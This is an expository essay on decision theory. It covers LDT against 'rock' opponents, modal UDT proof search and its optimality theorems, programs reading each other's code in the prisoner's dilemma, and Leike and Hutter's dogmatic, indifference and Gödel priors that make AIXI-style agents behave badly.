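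An LDT agent can't solve this by turning itself into a rock. Its opponent would give in to a natural rock, but would see that the agent had become one to get the $9 and would refuse.

The essay then argues that every agent X does worse than some other agent in some problem. The argument has two cases, depending on how X plays against the $9 rock.

If X always names $1 against the rock, the problem it loses is playing against X. By symmetry, X gets at most $5 on average, while the rock gets $9. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, the problem it loses is playing against the rock. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more than $1, so it averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it gets $1 every time.

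The main objection is that playing against an LDT agent isn't a fair problem. A natural rock and a robot that somebody built to demand $9 take the same action, but the LDT agent gives in only to the rock. The payoff therefore depends on how the player came to make its demand, so the game fails the replacement test.

The essay's author replied that a definition of fairness that excludes games against LDT agents is a strange basis for calling LDT the best theory. The author also suggested repairing the argument by taking any class of acceptable problems and counting an agent as acceptable only if playing against it is an acceptable problem. The argument then applies to every acceptable agent.

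The repair works for extensional problems if playing against the rock is also acceptable. It should be, because a rock responds to nobody. An agent X that responds only to its opponent's action must treat natural rocks and purpose-built robots alike. If X gives in to a demand for $9, both get $9 from it, and X loses to them. If X doesn't always give in, it loses to the $1 rock. Either way, the problem is fair. X can avoid both losses only by responding to the opponent's origins, but then X is itself the kind of opponent that the fairness condition excludes.

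Some defenders of LDT said that the agent should give in to an unfair demand only some of the time, so that making such demands doesn't pay. In this game, it would name $1 against a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9. A player who demands $9 then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which removes the incentive to build such robots. But a natural rock doesn't respond to incentives, so the agent loses money by using this policy against it. The agent averages about $0.56, while the $1 rock gets $1. The essay's author pointed out that this is the second possibility in the essay's argument.

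Others objected to comparing an agent with a rock at all, because a rock wants nothing and so can't win anything. They argued that if a person painted the number and put the rock there, the real opponent is that person, and the LDT agent should respond to that person's plan. Another commenter said that calling the rock "more rational" in one game is like calling it rational to buy a lottery ticket because it turned out to be the winning one. These are reasonable objections to the word "irrational" in the title, but they don't affect the mathematical point that no agent gets the highest payoff in every problem.

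The author agreed that this is a "no free lunch" result, a proof that no method is best everywhere. The author was disputing the narrower belief that an LDT agent never has reason to regret its theory because it can always imitate whatever agent the environment favours. An LDT agent can't do that in this game because the opponent can tell an imitation from the original.

### The opponent that a Bayesian cannot expect

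One commenter pointed out that, for any computable decision procedure, one can build an environment that computes the procedure's output and responds in the most harmful way. Applying this construction to a perfect Bayesian that acts forever leads to a precise restriction on its prior.

Let π be a deterministic policy. Let μ<sub>π</sub> be the environment that gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent does what π prescribes and 1 otherwise. For a fixed π, this is an ordinary environment. At every step, π gets 0, while a policy that always departs from π gets 1.

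Now suppose that π is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives μ<sub>π</sub> a positive weight w. Each zero that arrives is exactly what μ<sub>π</sub> predicts, so its weight never falls below w. Departing from π at every step would earn the full reward if μ<sub>π</sub> is the true environment. The agent must therefore always think that a value of at least w is available:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h)\ \ge\ w(\mu_\pi\mid h)\ \ge\ w(\mu_\pi) > 0$$

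But Leike's convergence result implies that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value must approach the true value, 0. The estimate eventually falls below w, so the agent is no longer following the policy it considers best. This contradicts the assumption that π is Bayes-optimal.

A deterministic perfect Bayesian gives no weight to the environment that defeats it at every step. If the agent is computable, that environment is too, so no computable agent can be Bayes-optimal for a prior that covers every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so this restriction does not apply to it, and the environment that would defeat it at every step is not among those it considers.

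## What a decision theory can still guarantee on fair problems

An agent that loses a problem designed to defeat it may have chosen badly or lacked a fact. We can find out which by telling it the fact and giving it the same problem again. In the ten-box problem, suppose somebody tells a TDT agent that the money is in box 1. If the predictor simulated a TDT agent that had not heard this, the real agent knows that its own choice didn't determine where the money went, so it takes box 1 and wins. An agent that always takes box 7 would still lose after hearing the same hint.

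To make this test exact, we need an agent whose facts are clearly separate from its way of choosing. *Modal UDT*, the version of updateless decision theory written in provability logic, is such an agent. Its facts are the axioms it reasons from.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Modal UDT has a list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a numbered list of actions. It chooses as follows:

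1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order, and take the first one that provably leads to that outcome.
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the second-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take action 1.

"Action i provably leads to outcome j" means that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that if the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs, written □(A<sub>i</sub> → U<sub>j</sub>).

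Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the same search to choose between policies. In one example, a researcher has the source code of an AI system that plays the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he predicts that the system will pay. The search starts with the best outcome for the system, which is to lose nothing. A policy of paying doesn't lead to that outcome, because the researcher blackmails any system that would pay. A policy of refusing provably does, because he bases his prediction on the system's source code. The search therefore stops at that outcome, and the system refuses to pay.

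In logic, a false statement implies everything, so if PA proves that a program never takes some action, it also proves that if the program takes that action, the best outcome follows. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the search can therefore recommend the wrong action for a program that always outputs "Low". Modal UDT doesn't make this mistake about itself, because if it acted on such a proof, it would take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take, and PA would have proved something false.

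### A true axiom for every fair problem

In a provably extensional problem, the outcome provably depends only on the action, so a payoff map f gives the outcome f(i) of each action i. Modal UDT can still lose, because f may be hard to work out from the problem's description.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from a theorem about this difficulty. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can, provided that it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The simplest choice of φ is the payoff map itself:

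$$\varphi = P_{f(1)}(\text{always take action }1)\wedge\dots\wedge P_{f(m)}(\text{always take action }m)$$

Each part gives the outcome for an agent that always takes one particular action. The search can stay within provability logic, because PA with φ proves a statement ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ.

To prove the theorem, let j* be the best outcome in the map, and let i* be the first action that leads to it. φ and extensionality imply that if the agent takes i*, it gets j*. The search will therefore stop at this pair if it hasn't stopped already. Suppose it stops earlier, at action i and outcome j. Then j is at least as good as j*, and the statement "if the agent takes i, it gets j" is true because it follows from true axioms. The agent takes i, so it gets j. No agent can do better than j*, so j must be j*.

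We can try this on the "evil" problem for modal UDT, with two actions and two outcomes. Let the *plain agent* be modal UDT with no axioms beyond PA. An agent gets the better outcome if it acts differently from the plain agent, and the worse one otherwise.

The plain agent can't act differently from itself, so it can't get the best outcome. "If it takes action 1, it gets the best outcome" is therefore equivalent to "it doesn't take action 1". PA can't prove this, because the plain agent would respond to the proof by taking action 1. The same reasoning applies to action 2. The agent then moves on to the second-best outcome, finds a proof that action 1 leads to it, and stops searching. It takes action 1, so the true payoff map gives the best outcome for action 2.

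In this problem, φ amounts to the statement that the plain agent takes action 1. An *informed agent*, which runs modal UDT with φ as an extra axiom, searches in the same order:

| Statement | Plain agent, using PA | Informed agent, using PA and φ |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 leads to the best outcome | No proof | No proof |
| Action 2 leads to the best outcome | No proof | Proof, so it takes action 2 |
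| Action 1 leads to the second-best outcome | Proof, so it takes action 1 | Not reached |

The informed agent chooses by the same method and gets the best outcome, so the plain agent lost because it lacked a fact. But a designer can build another evil problem around the informed agent. For every provably extensional problem, some axiom lets modal UDT do as well as possible, but no single axiom works for every problem.

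The theorem is less trivial than it may seem. Although φ more or less gives the agent the answer, many agents can't use it. An agent that always takes action 1 would get the second-best outcome here whatever axioms we gave it.

The theorem compares the agent with others that might have taken its place. We could also ask what the same agent would have received if it had chosen differently. The plain agent would have gained nothing, because if its algorithm had returned action 2, the problem would have punished action 2, and the agent would still have received the second-best outcome.

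### Doing as well as a rival

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which Paul Christiano suggested. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets an outcome at least as good as any rival decision theory's, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and imply which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets.

This is because, in an extensional problem, an action leads to the same outcome for every agent that takes it. Modal UDT can therefore prove that taking the rival's action would lead to the rival's outcome. Its search stops at that action and outcome or at an earlier pair, whose outcome is at least as good.

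So if a rival beats modal UDT on a provably extensional problem, and modal UDT's axioms are true, those axioms did not imply both the rival's action and its outcome. When judging a counterexample, we can check whether the axioms imply both.

The variant of Problem 1 in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent that has already heard that the CDT agent takes both boxes is not an exception. The UDT agent earns less than its rival, but it has been told only the rival's action, not the rival's payoff of $1,001,000. If it were also told the payoff, modal UDT would take both boxes. The simulated agent would have the same hint and do the same, so box B would be empty and the hint would be false. An agent could use the full hint only if the predictor had simulated an agent that lacked it.

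We also don't need to write a special axiom for each problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n settles any given formula of provability logic that has no blanks, as long as n is large enough. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* traces this fact to a book by the logician George Boolos. Modal UDT therefore does as well as possible on any provably extensional problem when its proof system is PA+n, with n large enough for that problem.

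For the two-action evil problem, PA+2 is far enough. If B<sub>1</sub> means "the plain agent takes action 1", the fixed point is

$$B_1\leftrightarrow(\Box\bot\vee\neg\Box\Box\bot)$$

The second half, ¬□□⊥, is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which is an axiom of PA+2. So an agent that uses PA+2 can prove that the plain agent takes action 1.

The guarantee applies only to outcomes that follow with certainty. Soares and Fallenstein note that searching for proofs is a problem in a random environment, where an action may lead to several outcomes and the agent can't prove that any one of them will follow. One could instead compute expected utility conditional on each action, but a deterministic agent has probability zero of taking any action except the one it will take, and the usual rule for conditioning is undefined for events of probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover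 an agent that maximises expected utility under a prior.

### When the agent can't tell that it lacks a fact

In the evil problem, the plain agent can prove that either action would bring it the second-best outcome, and it has no better choice. A version of the 5-and-10 problem is more troubling. In it, action 2 always brings the middle outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst.

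Assuming that PA proves only true statements, any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But modal UDT with PA takes action 2. PA can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything. The agent's search would then succeed at its first step, and the agent would take action 1. PA can prove that this is the only way the agent could take action 1. An inconsistent PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, which triggers the worst outcome. So the agent correctly proves that if it takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome, and it chooses action 2.

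The agent has a proof of what each action leads to, so it has no sign that its information is inadequate. Yet an agent that always takes action 1 does better. A stronger proof system helps here too, since modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1 and gets the best outcome. But if we rewrite the problem so that the worst outcome depends on what PA+1 proves, that agent loses as well.

This is consistent with the theorem because the problem isn't provably extensional. The payoff depends only on the action, but provability logic can't prove that it does. Someone who tests a counterexample only by swapping in agents that act alike would find nothing unfair about it.

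### Two universes that no modal theory can win

The theorem also breaks down if the payoff depends on what a predictor can prove about the agent. Two very simple universes show how badly it can fail. In each, the agent chooses a or b, and the outcome is either good or bad:

$$U_1\text{ is good}\leftrightarrow\Box(\text{agent takes }a)\qquad U_2\text{ is good}\leftrightarrow\Box(\text{agent takes }b)$$

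An agent that always takes a wins in the first universe, and one that always takes b wins in the second. No modal decision theory can win in both, though it seems that a good theory should, by taking a in the first and b in the second.

The proof begins with the lemma that if PA is inconsistent, a modal theory takes the same action in both universes. A modal theory can refer to its universe only inside boxes, that is, in statements about what PA proves. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so all those statements are true in both universes, and the theory's action can't depend on which universe it is in.

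Now suppose that some theory wins in both universes. PA must then prove that the theory takes a in the first and b in the second, and so that it acts differently in the two. PA can also prove the lemma, and from these two results it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no modal theory wins in both.

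A theory may still take a in the first universe and b in the second, but it loses because PA can't prove both facts. Another agent might take the same actions and get better outcomes, so the problems aren't extensional. Someone who accepts only extensional problems can therefore exclude this pair, but they must also exclude the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor proves what the agent will do.

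Giving the predictor more axioms doesn't seem to remove the difficulty for modal theories as defined here. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that if the universes used PA+100, an agent could win in both by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. But if PA+100 is inconsistent, both universes are good whatever the agent does, so a modal theory still can't distinguish them. The rest of the argument then holds with PA+100 in place of PA.

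The post is about an escalating version of modal UDT, which moves up to a stronger proof system each time a search fails, so its later searches can prove that the earlier ones found nothing. A conjecture held that a predictor could always foresee what this agent does if the predictor's proof system was stronger than any the agent used. The post shows that the conjecture is false, because the predictor can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent, in which case the agent might have acted differently. In one of the post's environments, an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating modal UDT. The post suggests giving the predictor every true statement which says, roughly, that all whole numbers pass some test a program can carry out, though no program could list all of these statements.

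### Programs that read each other's source code

If two programs read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, each one is both agent and predictor. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which a program could be the best player of this version of the game, and found several obstacles.

No program can get the best available result against every opponent, because an opponent can cooperate with every other program and defect against that one, as in *Discrimination*. The problem remains even if we consider only modal agents, which respond to what their opponents provably do and not to how their code is written. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

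TrollBot is an example. It cooperates with a program X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects. The best reply to DefectBot is to defect, since cooperating only lowers X's payoff. But a program that provably cooperates with DefectBot gets TrollBot's cooperation and can exploit it by defecting, so no program can get the best result against both. TrollBot's move doesn't depend on who wrote X or how X reasons, but it still punishes X for making the best move in a different game.

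Another opponent, WaitFairBot, exploits the fact that any modal agent has limited power to predict. There is one version for each whole number K:

$$\text{WaitFairBot}_K(X)=C\ \leftrightarrow\ \neg\Box^{K+1}\bot\ \wedge\ \Box\big(\neg\Box^{K}\bot\rightarrow X(\text{WaitFairBot}_K)=C\big)$$

Here C means "cooperates", and □<sup>K</sup> is a row of K boxes. WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates in return. Barasz and colleagues report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> once K is large enough, even though WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> looks like a reasonable opponent and both sides would gain from cooperating. They omit the proof for length.

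The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent cannot tell apart opponents that provably behave alike. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot applies the same test, so it checks how X treats FairBot rather than how X treats JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact code could exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot provably behave alike. So the best result against JustBot depends on whether agents are allowed to tell opponents apart by their code.

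Barasz and colleagues expect that nobody would meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and they consider their PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Their 2014 list of open problems included whether there is a natural and useful definition of the best modal agent.

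### What is lost when computation is limited

Modal UDT sometimes acts because no proof exists, but a program that has searched for a long time can't in general tell whether a proof will turn up later. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give their agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. They accept this because they want to define the best choice, not provide a practical algorithm.

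A computer can decide which formulas of provability logic are provable, so problems written entirely in that logic don't require the oracle. Barasz and colleagues checked their prisoner's dilemma results with a program that works this way. In richer settings, an agent can limit itself to proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems carry over to such agents with the right parameters. The optimality theorem also has a more complicated version for bounded proofs.

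These bounded agents are far from practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. A real agent would need some way of guessing where to look for proofs.

An agent with a time limit can also lack a fact that its axioms already imply. Suppose action 1 yields a reward only if a certain digit of π, far beyond any that people have computed, is even, and action 2 yields one only if the digit is odd. PA already settles the question, so the agent needs no new axiom, but if it can't finish the calculation, it may choose wrongly and lose to an agent that always takes the right action by luck. If somebody tells the first agent the digit, it will do as well as its rival.

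## Checking whether the prior makes the Bayesian agent behave badly

A Bayesian agent with unlimited computing time can do badly even in an environment that never predicts it, simulates it or reads its code. The environments in this section respond only to the agent's actions, so they pass the replacement test, and the theorems about Bayesian agents apply to them. If the agent does badly in one of them, the cause is its prior.

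A small example of a prior causing bad behavior was the agent that always went Left because it believed a single step Right might make the reward 0 forever. A broader prior doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Leike and Hutter proved that a prior can be as broad as AIXI's and still keep the agent following almost any policy.

### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with a computable policy π, which can be as foolish as we like, and an ordinary AIXI mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that copies ξ exactly for as long as the agent does what π prescribes. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0, and it goes on paying 0 forever. The new mixture combines ν with ξ:

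$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture includes ξ, so every computable environment still has positive weight. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind ξ′ *dogmatic*, because the threat of zero reward forever makes AIXI follow π as if it were an ideology.

Take ε = 0.1. The environment ν then starts with a weight of 0.5 and the old mixture with 0.05. (The definition allows weights that add up to less than 1.) Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Both parts of the mixture gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so updating only rescales the weights:

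$$\frac{0.5}{0.55}\approx 0.909,\qquad \frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx 0.091$$

Let v be the value that the old mixture gives to following π from now on.

| Next action | Value in ν (weight 0.909) | Value in the old mixture (weight 0.091) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What π prescribes, then keep to π | v | v | v |
| Anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.091 |

The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It may deviate from π only when it expects 0.1 or less, and so has little to lose.

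Experience never corrects the belief because the two parts of the mixture differ only in what happens after a deviation, and the agent never deviates. After a million steps of following π, the weights are still 0.909 and 0.091. In the version of the proof in Leike's thesis, every environment has a twin that behaves identically under π but gives zero reward forever after a deviation, and with ε = 0.1 the twin has at least nine times the weight. While following π, the agent can learn which pair of twins it is in, but not which twin.

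If the threat were empty, a single deviation would be enough to show it. ν rules out any positive reward after a deviation, so such a reward would reduce the weight of ν to zero, and the agent would behave like an ordinary AIXI from then on. The agent wouldn't have to take the risk itself if it could start from a record in which some other agent had left π and received a positive reward. Like modal UDT in its evil problem, the dogmatic agent lacks a fact, but it could discover this one by acting. It doesn't try because, under its prior, deviating looks worse than following π.

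This trouble does not arise for an agent that only makes forecasts and has no influence on what it sees next. With enough data, such an agent overcomes any bias in a prior that gives weight to every hypothesis. An acting agent chooses its own data, so its bias can survive forever. Aslanides (2016) draws this contrast in *AIXIjs*, a thesis that accompanies a software implementation of AIXI's variants.

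### What a dogmatic agent will put up with

Suppose the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each mistake. Let π be a policy that is right about every third bit. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π averages one third, while an agent that guesses at random averages one half. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the dogmatic agent also learns to predict its own rewards, so it eventually foresees its mistakes. It still makes them because it expects to average one third if it keeps following π, and almost nothing if it deviates from π to correct them.

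A *bandit* problem is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. Suppose arm A pays 0.2 on average, arm B pays 0.9, and the dogmatic policy is always to pull A. Once the agent has learned what A pays, it expects 0.2 from A and at most 0.091 from B, so it pulls A again. It never switches, and earns on average 0.7 less per round than it would from B. Leike and Hutter note that a suitable dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to any arm with a positive average payout, or to any loop of states that pays something.

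The construction can also make AIXI imitate a policy. For any computable policy π and any positive margin, some prior makes AIXI earn within that margin of what π earns in every environment. To prove this, Leike and Hutter first pick a number of steps k so large that discounting makes everything after step k negligible. There are only finitely many possible histories of up to k steps, and the old mixture gives π a positive value after each of them, so they can choose an ε below all these values. The agent then has no reason to leave π during the first k steps. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, π doesn't have to be computable, since a finite table can store its actions for all the histories that matter.

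The claim that "a perfect Bayesian would never do that" is empty until someone specifies the prior. Likewise, showing that an AIXI acts stupidly in an ordinary environment may show only that its prior is strange. An AIXI with a strange prior can get close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence score.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because the dogmatic agent is still Bayes-optimal for its own prior, and all its weights are positive.

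### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a bad prior that makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter replace AIXI's usual universal Turing machine with one that treats the first m bits of every program as a key, one bit per step. At each of these steps, the machine flips the agent's action if the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0, then passes it to the rest of the program.

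All keys have the same length, so they get the same weight. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 at the first step and 0 for action 0, an equally probable environment does the reverse, so each action has an expected reward of 0.5. The reward may reveal the key bit for the first step, but this doesn't help at the second step, which has its own bit. Averaged over all keys, the observations and rewards of the first m steps have the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

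An agent with this prior has no reason to prefer any action over another, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Two perfect Bayesians with the same indifference prior could behave in opposite ways, and one of them might be very successful. The construction extends to more than two actions, but the proof assumes a fixed lifetime of m steps. It no longer applies if the agent starts to care about more steps while the machine stays the same.

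### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a case aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches through programs that propose actions and state a lower bound on the value their policy will achieve. It accepts a program only if it finds a proof of limited length that the program never overstates this bound. At each step, it runs the accepted programs for a limited time and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest bound.

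Leike modifies the reference machine so that, at step k, it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA). If it found one, it would output a value of 2, although values cannot exceed 1. Assuming PA is consistent, the search never succeeds and the modified machine behaves exactly like the original. But PA can prove that if the search did succeed, no program's value estimates would be valid. A proof in PA that some program's estimates are valid would therefore also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs and never acts, whatever its limits on time, program length and proof length.

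Unlike the dogmatic and indifference priors, the Gödel prior doesn't harm AIXI itself. The two machines produce the same outputs, so the environments keep the same weights. The prior harms only agents that have to prove things about the machine's description, such as AIXItl. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. A simpler approximation that doesn't search for proofs approaches AIXI as its computing time grows.

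### The reply that such priors are unnatural

Nobody would build an agent with one of these priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines that define them should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine without just listing the ones we dislike.

One possible criterion is the cost of translation. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads a translator, called a compiler. We could require both compilers between a proposed machine and a reference machine to be short, so that neither makes very complicated environments look simple. Leike works out upper bounds on these costs for all three priors. In his table, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x on the good machine:

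| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the good one | Extra bits to run the good machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(good machine) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(good machine) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(good machine) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

For ε = 0.1, −log₂ ε is about 3.3, so any program for the good machine needs at most 4 extra bits on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction mostly requires describing the policy, and a policy such as "always do nothing" has a very short description. A limit on the extra bits needed for translation would rule out an indifference prior for a long lifetime, because m would be large, but the limit would have to be very strict to rule out a dogmatic prior for a simple policy.

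Those 4 bits matter far more for acting than for predicting. When an agent uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most about as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. Adding 4 bits raises this limit by about 4 mistakes in total. For AIXI, the same change of machine can lower the reward at every step forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the *invariance theorems*, which guarantee that changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant.

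The criterion also needs a reference machine to measure from, so we still have to ask which machine is natural. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing one. He starts with a string of a million random bits, which a random program on an ordinary machine prints with probability about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. He then defines a bad machine that prints the string when its input is 0, and passes everything after the first bit to the ordinary machine when its input begins with 1. On the bad machine, the string has a probability above one half.

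The bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Müller hoped that unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate, so he imagined a random walk among the universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares would measure naturalness without depending on any particular starting point.

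The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next, with a probability that rises quickly towards 1 along the chain. A walk that enters the chain may never leave it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also argues that other attempts will fail. If we take any collection of machines that seems natural and replace each string they print with a different one, following a fixed computable rule, the new collection has all the same mathematical properties. There is therefore no purely mathematical reason to prefer either collection. The walk does settle on some restricted collections of machines, but by the same argument none of them is uniquely natural.

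Müller's hard-to-imitate test would easily detect his own bad machine, because that machine contains a million hidden bits. A dogmatic machine for a simple policy contains very few, so even a working version of the test might not have detected it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on advanced AI, argues that AIXI's universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That is a good defence of giving more weight to simpler environments, but it doesn't settle which language to measure simplicity in, and the dogmatic prior comes from a particular choice of language. The report claims only that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, which is also true when that prior is the dogmatic one.

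A natural machine would not remove every failure either. According to Leike, Laurent Orseau proved that for any prior over all computable environments, a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too early in some of them. It decides that its current strategy is good enough and misses an improvement that becomes available later.

### When a bad prior does no harm

Leike and Hutter mention two cases in which the threat fails. One is sequence prediction by an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the example above, the dogmatic agent accepted a sure mistake now because it expected π to earn one third on average later. If only the next reward counts, following π is worth almost nothing when the agent foresees a mistake, so even a small chance of a reward makes deviating better. Eventually the agent deviates, gets a reward of 1, and learns that the threat was empty.

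This exception depends on the task. In the bandit problem, the agent expects 0.2 from the next pull of arm A and at most 0.091 from arm B, so an agent that cares only about its next reward stays with A too.

The other case concerns *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic, roughly, if the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. An agent's *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that account for nearly all of the discounted reward. Hutter proved that if this horizon grows without limit and the agent's prior covers only finite ergodic Markov decision processes, then the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment from the start.

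The proof relies on the fact that exploring such an environment to any given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps become a smaller share of it, so exploring eventually becomes worthwhile for the agent, whatever its prior.

Both conditions are demanding. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount each step by a fixed factor, so their horizon never grows. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always carry at least 99% of the discount weight. To such an agent, a punishment that lasts ten thousand steps looks much like one that never ends. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can trap it even among ergodic environments. He also stresses that the agent's prior has to exclude all other environments. The guarantee doesn't apply if the world is forgiving but the prior gives some probability to worlds that are not.

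If a Bayesian agent does badly in an ordinary environment, these conditions suggest checking whether its prior includes environments where a mistake can never be undone, and how much reward the agent thinks it would risk by finding out whether it is in one.

### Simulations and added exploration

Aslanides reports using his software to demonstrate that a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent from exploring. In his other experiments, the prior has milder effects. Most of these experiments use a ten-by-ten grid, where one tile hides a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time when the agent is on it.

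In one comparison, an agent knew there was only one dispenser, so it stopped searching after finding it. Another agent's prior treated each tile separately and gave every tile a high probability of being a dispenser. Finding one didn't change its beliefs about the other tiles, so it kept exploring and earned less on average. A prior can evidently reduce reward by encouraging too much exploration as well as too little.

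These programs only roughly approximate a perfect Bayesian, because they consider a small set of environments and plan by sampling possible futures. In one experiment, the Bayesian agent earned clearly less reward than agents that ignore reward and look for improbable observations, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this. The proof is much better evidence for the dogmatic effect than any of the simulations.

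*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys several proposed remedies that add exploration to the agent without changing its prior. A *BayesExp* agent interrupts the usual Bayesian policy for a burst of information-gathering whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. A *Thompson sampling* agent picks an environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current weight, and acts as if it were the real one for an effective horizon before picking again.

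Thompson sampling can overcome the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, about one pick in eleven comes from the old mixture instead of ν. Sooner or later the agent picks an environment in which arm B is better, pulls B, receives a reward, and drops ν for good. But if ν is real, the same procedure leaves the agent with zero reward forever. Exploration can also hurt performance in harmless environments. In 50 runs on Aslanides's grid, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps, and it did worse than the ordinary Bayesian agent, though better than Q-learning with random exploration.

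Another agent in the survey assumes that the simplest environment not yet ruled out is the real one. This assumption doesn't protect the agent against a bad machine. If the machine makes ν the simplest environment, the agent follows π forever, because following π never rules ν out. The agent did well on a grid where the simplest description happened to be true, but it failed when rewards were random.

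More recent work has not removed the dependence on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues describe the dogmatic prior as a known failure mode of AIXI and say that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) instead questions whose beliefs the prior should represent. A prior that a designer gives an agent is part of the agent's algorithm, and it makes little sense to judge the agent relative to a part of itself. The paper therefore evaluates the agent's policy by the beliefs of the designer or of some third party.

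This gives a clearer sense in which the dogmatic agent behaves badly. Its caution is justified in ν, where no policy does better than π. Suppose, though, that the designer of the bandit agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that leaving arm A brings zero reward forever, and is otherwise confident that B gives a reward of 0.9. By the designer's beliefs, pulling B is worth almost 0.9 and pulling A is worth 0.2. The designer should therefore replace the agent, even though it updates and maximises correctly.

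## Choosing a standard: average, dominance or long-run performance

The dogmatic agent does as well as possible when judged by its own prior, but badly when judged by its designer's. To decide whether one agent beats another in general, we need a way to combine results from many environments into a single verdict. How well a perfect Bayesian rates depends on which of the usual standards we use, and some of them don't distinguish a good agent from a useless one.

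### Equal weights for every possibility

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, and each pays 0 or 1. There are four possible tables of rewards, and we can average over them with equal or unequal weights:

| Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

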